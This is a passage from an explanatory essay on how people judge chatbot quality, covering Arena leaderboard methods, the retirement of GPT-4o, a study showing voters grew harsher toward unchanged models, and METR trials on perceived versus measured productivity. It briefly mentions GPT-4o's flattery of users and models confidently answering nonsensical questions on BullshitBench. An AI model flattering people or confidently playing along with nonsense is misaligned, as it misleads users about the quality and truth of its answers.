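Moondra and colleagues would replace the single ranking with a few. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to Arena votes, most of them for one language, language family or task, or for a combination such as Arabic and coding. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning answer a high enough chance of winning. One of their methods starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes, until nearly every vote is covered.

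Five rankings together covered more than 96 percent of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21 percent at the same threshold, which appears to be a 65 percent chance of winning. But the researchers scored the rankings on the votes used to fit them, and counted a vote as covered if any of the five predicted it correctly. A ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote between models with well-separated ratings, even if the voters had chosen at random. Groups could also be as small as 50 votes, fewer than the 52 models in the data, so some rankings could contain large rating gaps that came mostly from chance.

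The researchers also report that 72 percent of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. In the example of X and Y, 80 percent would cancel whether or not the public was divided. Better evidence of division is that ratings were much further apart within groups of votes sorted by language than within random groups. This suggests that speakers of different languages want different models, or that models are better in some languages than in others.

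Moondra and colleagues also used their rankings to choose sets of models. They estimated each model's chance of doing at least as well as the answer that won each vote, and counted the vote as covered if that chance was at least 80 percent. The top six models on the global ranking covered 21 percent of votes, while sets of six chosen by their two methods covered 39 and 61 percent. Three of the global top five were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reader who had tried one would have learned little from trying another.

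A site could use this work to show a German speaker a German ranking, or to recommend several models that differ from one another. Haghtalab and colleagues would keep one list but reorder its top. Either approach would probably help people choose a model. It's less clear that they would have helped GPT-4o's supporters, because both studies divide votes by topic or language, and people who want a warm conversational style may be spread across all topics and languages. GPT-4o was seventh in one of Moondra and colleagues' sets of ten models and absent from the other.

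### How many people lost out

The protesters were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Wu found posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. In Lai's sample, ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts. But these counts are better evidence of how strongly some users felt than of how many were affected.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* gives an unofficial estimate of roughly 800,000 people for that 0.1 percent.

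The 0.1 percent figure understates demand because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paid subscribers could use the model selector. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only now and then, and anyone who had already cancelled. By January, OpenAI had spent months rerouting some emotional conversations and making newer models warmer, so the figure doesn't measure how many people in August wanted GPT-4o back.

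Even so, the correction would have to be very large to bring the share of GPT-4o's remaining users close to the 40 percent in the example. If they were 2 percent of the public, local stability would guarantee GPT-4o a place only on a list of more than 50 models.

The most likely reading of the evidence is that most users benefited from GPT-5, with more accurate answers and less flattery, but OpenAI could have made a stronger case. Its launch post includes no A/B test results comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and no figures for user satisfaction or retention. Given what happened in April, a good A/B result wouldn't have settled the matter, but it would have shown whether typical users shared any of the protesters' dislike.

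A gain for most users also doesn't justify removing GPT-4o without notice. Keeping it for a few months would have cost OpenAI some money, but it would have let people adapt their work and compare the two models themselves, without harming those who preferred GPT-5. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this argument. It gave about two weeks' notice before the final retirement, and it now gives enterprise and education customers a limited transition period with older models (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

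OpenAI said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who switched to GPT-5.1 for its personality soon had to switch again. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

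## Unchanged models that Arena voters judged more harshly each month

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o knew that OpenAI had replaced it. Complaints are harder to interpret when users say a model has got worse and the company insists that nothing has changed, because the users may have noticed a real fault or may have become harder to please. Testing the second explanation requires blind judgments of the same unchanged models over a long period, which Arena had collected without planning to.

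In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published an analysis of 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1 percent, and for the same two models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

### Which models counted as frozen

Chen and colleagues treated 106 models as frozen: 33 dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with published weights, such as Llama 2 70B. They left out 23 others, including models with undated names, consumer products, models that search the web, and the Vicuna models, which LMSYS had upgraded without renaming.

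Eighteen of the dated snapshots came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the safest to treat as unchanged, because both companies also offered undated names that moved to newer versions, so the dated names were clearly meant to stay fixed. Some of the other dated names belonged to previews and experimental releases.

Votes between two frozen models made up 70 percent of all blind votes in the period and covered 2,231 different pairs. The period starts on 1 May 2023 because Arena added the "both are bad" button two days earlier.

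In Chen and colleagues' threshold model, voters can reject the same two models more often because they raise their threshold or notice more flaws in the same answers. The researchers call voters "pickier" in both cases. But the answers could also get worse, for example because people ask harder questions or someone changes the software that runs the models. Most of the study is an attempt to rule this out.

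### Comparing each pair with itself

Arena keeps adding strong models and retiring weak ones, so the overall share of "both are bad" votes could stay level even if voters became much stricter. Suppose the site had only two pairs of models:

| | Weak pair | Strong pair | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early month | 20% of 800 votes | 10% of 200 votes | 18% |
| Later month | 30% of 200 votes | 15% of 800 votes | 18% |

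Voters reject each pair 50 percent more often in the later month, but the overall rejection rate stays at 18 percent because most of the votes have moved to the strong pair.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving each pair its own baseline in a regression:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for this pair + *b* × (months since May 2023) + adjustments for the prompt

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so only a change in verdicts on the same pair can affect *b*, the monthly rise. In the example, rejections rise by 10 points for the weak pair and 5 for the strong pair, and the regression would give a figure between the two. Pairs with more votes, spread over a longer time, have more influence on the result.

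Arena's real figures resemble those in the example. The average rating of the models in its battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. A model drawn at random from the August battles should score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4 percent of battles at the start and 20.6 percent at the end.

That comparison depends somewhat on which months are compared. The share fell as low as 13.8 percent in between, and it was highest in August 2024, which has only two weeks of data. Even so, models improved greatly over the period without any lasting fall in rejections.

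### Rejections rose, but the order held

The standard error of the monthly rise is 0.18 points, so the estimate is more than nine standard errors above zero. This standard error allows for votes in the same week moving together, for instance after a news event. Without that allowance, it would be 0.07.

The result is also visible without a regression. Fourteen model pairs had at least fifty votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from an average of 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by roughly 1.5 points a month. The pairs included small open models as well as some of the strongest models of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 and Claude 2.0, which were paired with each other.

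The pace of the rise is less certain than the standard error suggests. When the researchers estimated each month separately, rejections of the same pairs were 6.5 points above their May 2023 level by December and 17.8 points above it by August 2024, an average of about 1.2 points a month. The rise was 1.10 points a month among pairs with votes over at least six months, and 1.91 among all pairs in 2024. Only 8 percent of the votes are from 2023, and the median vote belongs to a pair that Arena showed for about two months, so the long trend is estimated by linking short, overlapping comparisons.

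The rise was also uneven. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024, then jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May. The largest jump, 8.7 points, came on 7 August 2024, when daily battles rose by nearly 30 percent and a new ChatGPT model joined the site. A sudden influx of different visitors would explain this better than a change in everyone's standards, although we can't confirm this from the log. Without that final week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

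Voters did not become worse at telling the models apart. The extra rejections replaced votes that had picked a winner, while the share of ties barely changed. Among the votes that still picked a winner, the higher-rated model won about two-thirds of the time. In 2024, this share had a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month (standard error 0.13). If more people had been clicking carelessly, it would have moved towards 50 percent. Because the share was stable, a leaderboard would not have shown the rise in rejections.

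The 2023 data are messier. In the early months, when Arena had few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, then recovered about half of that by the end of the year. The evidence that relative judgments stayed stable while absolute ones became harsher therefore comes from 2024.

### Harder prompts, changed software or different voters

Harder prompts are the most difficult alternative explanation to rule out. As people learn what chatbots can do, they ask harder questions, so a model that handled the questions of 2023 might fail those of 2024.

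Arena's log records each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven tags for things like complexity and specialist knowledge, but not its text. A language model assigned the tags afterwards using the same written criteria for every prompt, so their meaning did not change over time. Adjusting for these features lowers the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Also adjusting for prompt length and whether the conversation had several turns lowers it to 1.57. On easy, single-turn English prompts, the rise is 1.30.

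The tags are crude, though. A request for a function that sorts a list and a request for a working game could both be tagged as problem solving and technical accuracy. Gostev (2026), an Arena staff member, says in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's own data, that people now ask much harder questions than they did in the site's early days.

Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much hidden differences between prompts could affect the trend. The recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only 2 percent of the variation in verdicts on the same pair. If complete knowledge of the prompts explained 10 percent, and the hidden features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, the rise would be 0.98 points a month. Complete knowledge would have to explain 23 percent for the rise to disappear. Harder prompts could well account for part of the trend,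 but only a very large hidden change could account for all of it.

Changes in how a company or Arena runs a frozen model are easier to test. The researchers repeated the analysis on the eight models that had passed their test for stable answer length, and separately on the dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots. The rise was smaller in both cases, which might suggest that changed software had caused some of it. But voters also rejected these models less often to begin with:

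| Votes included | Average share "both are bad" | Rise per month, in points | Rise as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 | 10% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 13.0% | 1.41 | 11% |
| Published weights | 23.2% | 2.12 | 9% |
| Stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 | 10% |
| Stable answer length, dated snapshots only | 10.8% | 0.97 | 9% |
| Easy English prompts, single turn | 14.7% | 1.30 | 9% |
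| Weakest third of pairs | 20.4% | 1.63 | 8% |
| Strongest third of pairs | 14.5% | 1.75 | 12% |

The rise relative to the average is about the same in every row. A change on Arena's side might produce such a regular pattern, but separate changes by OpenAI, Anthropic and the hosts of the open models would be unlikely to.

The code for Arena's voting page is public, and developers changed it 56 times during the period. Eleven of these changes were major, affecting at least 50 lines. If a redesign had drawn more attention to the "both are bad" button, the rejection rate should have jumped on that date. The rate shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the eleven major changes, the same as at 36 comparison dates with no major change nearby. Only two of the eleven shifts were statistically significant, and both were decreases.

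The researchers also estimated the trend within the periods between changes, so that a jump at a change could not contribute to it. The trend was 2.61 points a month between major changes and 1.03 between changes of any size. The lower figure is still more than three standard errors above zero, even though most of the periods were only a few days long. However, the dates come from the code's public history, and the live site may have changed later.

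The last alternative explanation is that different people were voting later, perhaps because enthusiasts arrived in 2023 and sceptics followed. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing voters with themselves, using 24,508 identifiers that appeared in the log over at least a month. Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month within this group. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. That estimate is based on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

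New voters also became harsher over time. In each identifier's first recorded vote, the rejection rate for the same pair of models rose by 1.25 percentage points per month. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than one in May 2023.

The identifiers come from network addresses, so one "voter" could be a household, an office or a university. Addresses that keep returning for months may be especially likely to belong to groups, and new people joining a group could look like one person becoming stricter. Looking at first votes partly avoids that problem, but people who first tried Arena in 2024 may have already been more critical than the early adopters. It would be a bit of a coincidence if both tests were wrong in the same direction. Still, the evidence that individuals became stricter is weaker than the evidence that votes became stricter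 overall.

### Why people might come to expect more

Chen and colleagues explain the trend with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson described in *Adaptation-level as a basis for a quantitative theory of frames of reference* (1948). According to the theory, people judge something by comparing it with a reference level that comes from their past experience. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* gives a simple version for satisfaction with pay:

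judgment = *k* × (this payment − average payment)

where *k* fits the result to a rating scale. The same formula can describe a chatbot's answers. If *k* is 1, an answer of quality 60 gets a score of +10 from someone used to answers of quality 50. Once that person is used to 65, the same answer gets −5.

In Helson's own version, according to *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, the reference level is a geometric mean of past experiences, weighted according to how recent they are. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* adds that only the average matters in the theory, not the spread around it. For chatbots, this would mean that people's expectations depend more on the answers they usually get than on the best answer they have seen.

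Experiments have found this kind of contrast within a single session. In *Beauty in abstract paintings*, people rated abstract images as more beautiful after seeing the least beautiful ones than after seeing the most beautiful.

Arena's voters showed no sign of becoming stricter right after seeing a strong model. The researchers could test this because the site chooses models largely at random. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 points stronger, voters were 0.11 points less likely to choose "both are bad" in their next vote, with a standard error of 0.09.

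Chen and colleagues say this fits a reference level that builds up slowly. A rough calculation shows how slowly. Across the whole period, rejections of the same pair rose by 7.3 points for every 100 points that the site's average model improved. If the previous battle made up a tenth of a voter's reference level, a model 100 points stronger in that battle should have raised rejections by about 0.7 points, which the study would easily have detected. An effect a tenth as large could have gone unnoticed.

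So a single battle probably accounts for at most about a hundredth of the reference level. Since the average identifier judged only three frozen pairs, almost all of the change would have to come from AI people used elsewhere. This would also explain why newcomers arrived with higher standards.

But the study has no record of what else the voters used. Average model quality on Arena rose in almost a straight line, so any other influence that grew steadily over those months would fit the data just as well. Adaptation is a plausible explanation of the trend, but the study did not test it directly.

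People may also change what they count as bad when bad examples become rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot diseased blood cells, describes conflicting evidence. People usually report fewer targets when targets are rare, but in some experiments they became more likely to call something a target. If Arena's voters responded the same way, they would have started to reject answers they once found acceptable. Nobody has tested this with chatbot answers.

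### Higher standards or closer scrutiny

We can't tell from a vote whether people raised their standards or got better at finding mistakes. If they got better at finding mistakes, the models of 2023 were always that bad and the first voters were too generous. If they raised their standards, the early votes were a fair record of what satisfied people at the time.

Gostev's own benchmark, BullshitBench, shows a fault that users could learn to notice. It has about 155 nonsensical questions, such as how much of the variation in a team's software release frequency is due to its code's indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. A good answer says the question makes no sense. The GPT and Gemini models he tested went along with the nonsense about half the time, often in fluent, confident prose. A user might be impressed by such an answer at first but reject a similar one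 a year later, after learning what to look for.

Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that could tell the two explanations apart. Researchers would let people use stronger or weaker AI on similar tasks, then ask everyone to judge the same saved answers, including some with known mistakes. If the people who had used stronger AI found more of the mistakes than the others, they were reading more closely. If they found the same mistakes but accepted fewer answers, their standards had risen.

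### Frozen models as a reference

The drift is similar enough across models that a company or leaderboard could correct for it. Of the eighteen unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more, seventeen were rejected significantly more often as time went on. Anyone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that almost all of them were getting worse.

For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated how the rejection rate changed from month to month in frozen pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. Suppose voters reject a model's pairs 12 percent of the time in January and 19 percent in June, while the rejection rate for the other pairs rises by 6 points. The corrected figure for June is 13 percent, so only one point of the rise is specific to that model.

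Across the eighteen models, this correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a clear rise, and one had a clear fall.

The correction removes the shared drift whatever its cause, so it cannot identify that cause. Harder prompts would affect the other pairs too, and subtracting their trend would remove that effect along with any change in people's standards. The result is good evidence against separate faults in seventeen models, but it does not show that the voters caused the drift.

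To use this method, a site would have to keep showing old models, which would use votes that could have gone to new ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest saving some prompts with their answers and asking people to judge them again later, which would keep the questions fixed too. Another of their suggestions is to ask voters each time both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

They don't want leaderboards to hide the uncorrected figures. If people now need more from AI, an old model does serve them less well, and a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that.

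A chatbot company could use the same approach when customers say its product has declined. It could show a random group of users unlabeled answers from an old frozen version and check whether the rejection rate for those answers has risen too. If it has, higher expectations or harder tasks probably explain at least some of the complaints. If only the current product's rejection rate has risen, the company should look for a fault, since products sometimes change while keeping the same name.

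The Arena trend is large enough for people to notice. For someone who asks twenty questions a week, a rise from 15.5 to 23.3 percent means going from about three failures a week to nearly five. Someone using only one chatbot would probably see more failures than that, because Arena voters press "both are bad" only when two models fail at once. But Arena's visitors choose to compare models and probably see more new ones than most people do, so their expectations may rise faster than the general public's.

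Gradually rising standards can't explain every wave of complaints. Rejections rise by 1.71 points a month, or about 0.4 points a week, so rising standards are a poor explanation if complaints about a product double in three days.

### Rejections since August 2024

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the study or repeated it with later votes yet. Gostev gives newer figures for "both are bad" votes, but they cover whichever models were on the site at each point, so they combine changes in the models, the prompts and the voters.

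He looked only at battles between the top 25 models. Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, voters rejected both answers about 17 to 20 percent of the time. The share then fell to about 12 percent and was around 9 percent by spring 2026.

These figures are consistent with the earlier trend, because the share of rejected answers can fall while standards rise if models improve even faster. But the standstill of 2023 and 2024, when better models did not reduce that share, was temporary. The share has since roughly halved among the strongest models, even though people probably ask harder questions now.

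Whether voters' standards are still rising, and how fast, is unknown. Arena could find out by repeating Chen and colleagues' analysis on the unchanged models it has shown voters since 2024. By the time of Gostev's talk, its text leaderboard had more than 5.5 million votes, about three times as many as the log Chen and colleagues used.

The improvement also depends on the task. Voters used to reject both answers to about a quarter of mathematics prompts, and that share has fallen steeply. For difficult software prompts of the kind experts write, the share fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Creative writing improved less. Gostev found little improvement on expert prompts about medicine, finance and law, possibly because developers had concentrated on other subjects. A mathematician and a lawyer who used the same series of models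 for two years could therefore disagree about whether AI was getting better.

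## Whether users can tell how much an AI helps them

People who use AI at work often estimate how much time it saves them, and others treat these estimates as evidence of how good a model is. Researchers can check the estimates only if they also measure the work. In the best-known trial, from early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Newer tools probably save programmers time, but there is still good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much.

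### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

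Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers could use AI on 136 of them. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They were free to ignore the AI.

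| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

If a task took a developer 119 minutes with AI, it would have taken about 100 minutes without AI, according to the trial. But a developer who believed AI had saved 20 percent of the time would have guessed 149 minutes.

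The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The 19 percent figure is itself based on working times that they reported. They could report their working time reasonably well and still misjudge the effect of AI, because judging that effect meant comparing each task with a version of it that they never did.

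If enthusiasm for AI had distorted the reported times, it would probably have made tasks done with AI look shorter and hidden some of the slowdown. Other outcome measures gave similar results.

Screen recordings, 74 of them usable, give some idea of what went wrong. Developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its work, or doing nothing on screen. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

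Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. Becker and colleagues list the possibility that developers traded speed for ease among the explanations with mixed or unclear evidence.

The trial was small, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for the slowdown. Even if the slowdown was only 2 percent, the developers' estimate was 22 points too optimistic. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to add, so the result is compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

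### Newer tools and a biased sample

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Tasks took the new developers 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

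Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the trial probably underestimated the benefit. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

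Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. The average saving is 27.5 percent, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 percent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

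The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to today's tools. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, though it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

Developers' reluctance to give up AI shows that they value it, but not how much time it saves them. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That comparison concerns effort as much as speed, and people may well keep using a tool that makes work easier even if it makes them slower. The developers in the first trial tended to keep using Cursor.

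A newer design avoids part of this problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

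This comes closer to showing whether people will get more done with a new release than with the previous model, which is what they want to know. METR chose the task, so nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But METR tested only one task, with an easily measured result, and the speed-up could be very different for someone writing a legal brief or maintaining an old program.

### What people say they gain now

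METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and doctoral students, between February and April 2026. The typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, and the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI can greatly speed up a task without adding much value, because people use it for things they would otherwise not have done. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of the two days it would have taken by hand. If the dashboard hardly matters to the project, that speedup adds little value. Someone who remembers only the speed will overestimate how much the AI helps.

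The answers also depended on the wording. METR expected two of its value questions to give roughly equivalent results, but they didn't. Some very high estimates look doubtful. Seven people claimed a tenfold gain on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR leans towards the first explanation. The respondents as a whole may also be atypical, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part.

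The median survey respondent, looking back, thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025. METR's first trial was under way then, and AI was slowing its developers down. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so they weren't necessarily wrong. METR knows of only one study that has compared beliefs with measured effects for the same people on the same measure, the 2025 trial of 16 developers. There is good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, but little evidence of how large their errors usually are.

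Company records offer another way to check people's estimates. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this meant for their research with a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If β was 0.5 and their other work didn't change, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa's estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times, partly because AI may speed up routine code more than important code. In Anthropic's own survey in March, the median employee claimed a fourfold gain.

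The two figures measure slightly different things, because Kwa counts only the help with coding. If AI also made staff 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But some of the new code may be padding. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

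Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The estimate is a useful check on the employees' fourfold figure, but it isn't precise enough to show how much they exaggerated, if they did.

### Satisfaction and measured results

Most user reports don't include an estimate of time saved. People say they like a model or find it helpful, which can be true even if it saves them very little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86 percent were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but around 60 percent said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although it saved them only 30 minutes a week. More than 100 saved over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

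These engineers weren't necessarily mistaken, because their satisfaction doesn't measure time saved. An assistant might spare them a job they hate, or save them two hours while causing a lot of frustration.

*KnowSim* (2026) compared people's ratings of a chatbot they used to work on mathematics with how much they learned, measured by tests before and after. People who rated their sessions higher tended to learn less, with a correlation of −0.27. The researchers checked whether this was only because more advanced participants had less left to learn, and concluded that it wasn't. A chatbot that gives people the answer may be more pleasant to use than one that makes them work it out, but people will probably learn less from it.

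*GAUGE* (2026) describes a test of AI agents in which three people rated each of 150 conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed its task. Their ratings of satisfaction, tone, clarity and helpfulness had no clear relationship with success. Only their ratings of whether they would use the agent again had a nominally significant correlation with success, and these were slightly lower for successful conversations. The five ratings were so similar that they all mostly measured whether the conversation felt good.

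The raters in that study were reading other people's conversations. A customer who asked an agent to change a flight would eventually find out whether it had, but someone reading only the transcript might not. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of judging an answer by reading it, as many Arena voters do, than about users who experience the consequences.

Some evidence suggests that users' ratings can follow ability. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports tests of coding agents with real users, who were more satisfied with Claude 4 Sonnet than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5. For the two Claude models, the correlation between differences in satisfaction and differences in benchmark scores was 0.66, so users tended to notice more improvement on the kinds of task where the benchmarks also showed more. For Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, the correlation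 was −0.18.

One possible reason is that two generations of Claude have similar styles, so users could more easily notice a difference in ability, while models from different companies differ in many other ways that users may like or dislike. But benchmark scores only stand in for the results of users' own work, so even the 0.66 doesn't show that users could tell how much each agent had helped them.

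*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, concludes that perceived productivity gains are more positive than objective measurements. But the studies measure so many different things that the review gives no single answer on whether the assistants make developers more productive.

### How a label changes the experience

People who try a new model usually know its name and have often seen its benchmark scores. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested the effect of such information. They asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two fictional AI models, both actually GPT-4o mini, with one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Of these participants, 173 also saw energy grades, a poor F for the five-star model and a good B for the three-star one.

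When people saw only the stars, 4.7 percent chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3 percent of those who also saw the energy grades. The researchers then compared ratings within the group that saw both.

| Choice | People | Median satisfaction | Median quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars, energy grade F | 105 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Three stars, energy grade B | 68 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

If we picked one person at random from each row, the one who had chosen the five-star model would be more satisfied about 63 percent of the time, counting ties as half. On Arena, a model that won 63 percent of its votes against another would lead by about 90 points. Ratings by separate people aren't the same as votes between two answers, but the comparison suggests that a label could matter as much as a substantial difference between models.

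Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning people had a worse experience because they expected one. That is plausible, but the participants chose their own model. People who care enough about energy to accept three stars may also be more critical of AI in general, and would then have given lower ratings whatever the label. A stronger test would assign the labels at random. The three-star label also combined a good energy grade with a poor performance rating, so we can't attribute the lower satisfaction to the "eco-friendly" part.

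An earlier study, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), avoided self-selection because the researchers decided what each person would be told. They gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to help them. In the first experiment, with 369 people, one group heard that the system watched them through their webcam, another heard that it responded to their mistakes, and the rest expected no help. In the second, 100 people did the puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system.

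Belief in the AI made people expect to do better, and they still rated their performance more highly after finishing the puzzles. But neither experiment found a significant effect on their error rate. People with higher expectations did solve more puzzles, though this could be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

High expectations can also backfire. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw good, neutral or bad ratings of a game before playing it. Good ratings made players more positive about a game that lived up to them, but more negative about one that didn't.

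*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found something similar with language models. Among 162 people, how well the model performed did not predict how their impressions of it changed. Impressions improved more among people who said the model had met their expectations, with standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires. An effect of 0.5 means that when people scored one standard deviation higher on expectations met, their impressions improved by half a standard deviation more. The cause could run the other way, since people who end up liking a model may be more inclined to say it met their expectations.

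### What this means for reports on a new model

An early review of a named model therefore reflects both the model's performance and the reviewer's expectations. If the company promised a great advance, a modest improvement could seem larger than it is to some people and disappointing to others. Reports from later months can be skewed by rising standards instead.

Leaderboards may influence users. Klesel and Messer modelled the information they showed people partly on Arena's leaderboard. If users are happier with a model because they know it ranks first, their reports will agree with the ranking even if they couldn't have told the model from its rivals. Agreement is much stronger evidence when users didn't know the ranking.

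Blind votes mostly avoid this error because they hide the models' names, but a blind vote on a single answer would have missed the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial. A voter could have seen that the AI's code looked good, but not how long a developer would later spend correcting it. Arena's voters compare two AI answers, not an AI answer with doing the work themselves, so a model could win every vote even if using it took longer than working without AI.

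People can't easily measure how much an AI helps them by keeping records of their own work. METR needed 246 tasks to get a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for the change in completion time. With twenty similar tasks, the interval would be about three and a half times as wide, so a developer who flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task, and timed each one carefully, would still be unlikely to detect a 20 percent change.

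A company with many customers could measure how much an AI helps them by running an A/B test for a few weeks, with both versions of the AI under the same name. It could track how much of the AI's work people kept, how often they had to redo it, and how long their projects took. It could also ask them how much they thought the AI had helped. Comparing their answers with the measurements would show how far such reports can be trusted for current models.

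Users are more reliable when they report a specific fault. Someone who says that an assistant forgot an instruction or deleted the wrong file is describing an event, not estimating how the day would have gone without AI. The company can look for the event in its logs, and some such complaints have proved right when the company's own tests had found nothing.

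## Claude in 2025 and 2026: quality drops that users noticed first

In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that users who had complained about Claude for weeks had noticed real faults. Its own tests had missed most of these faults. People have suspected chatbots of getting worse since at least 2023, when an early attempt to check led to a dispute over what counts as "worse."

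### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared answers to the same questions from the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers.

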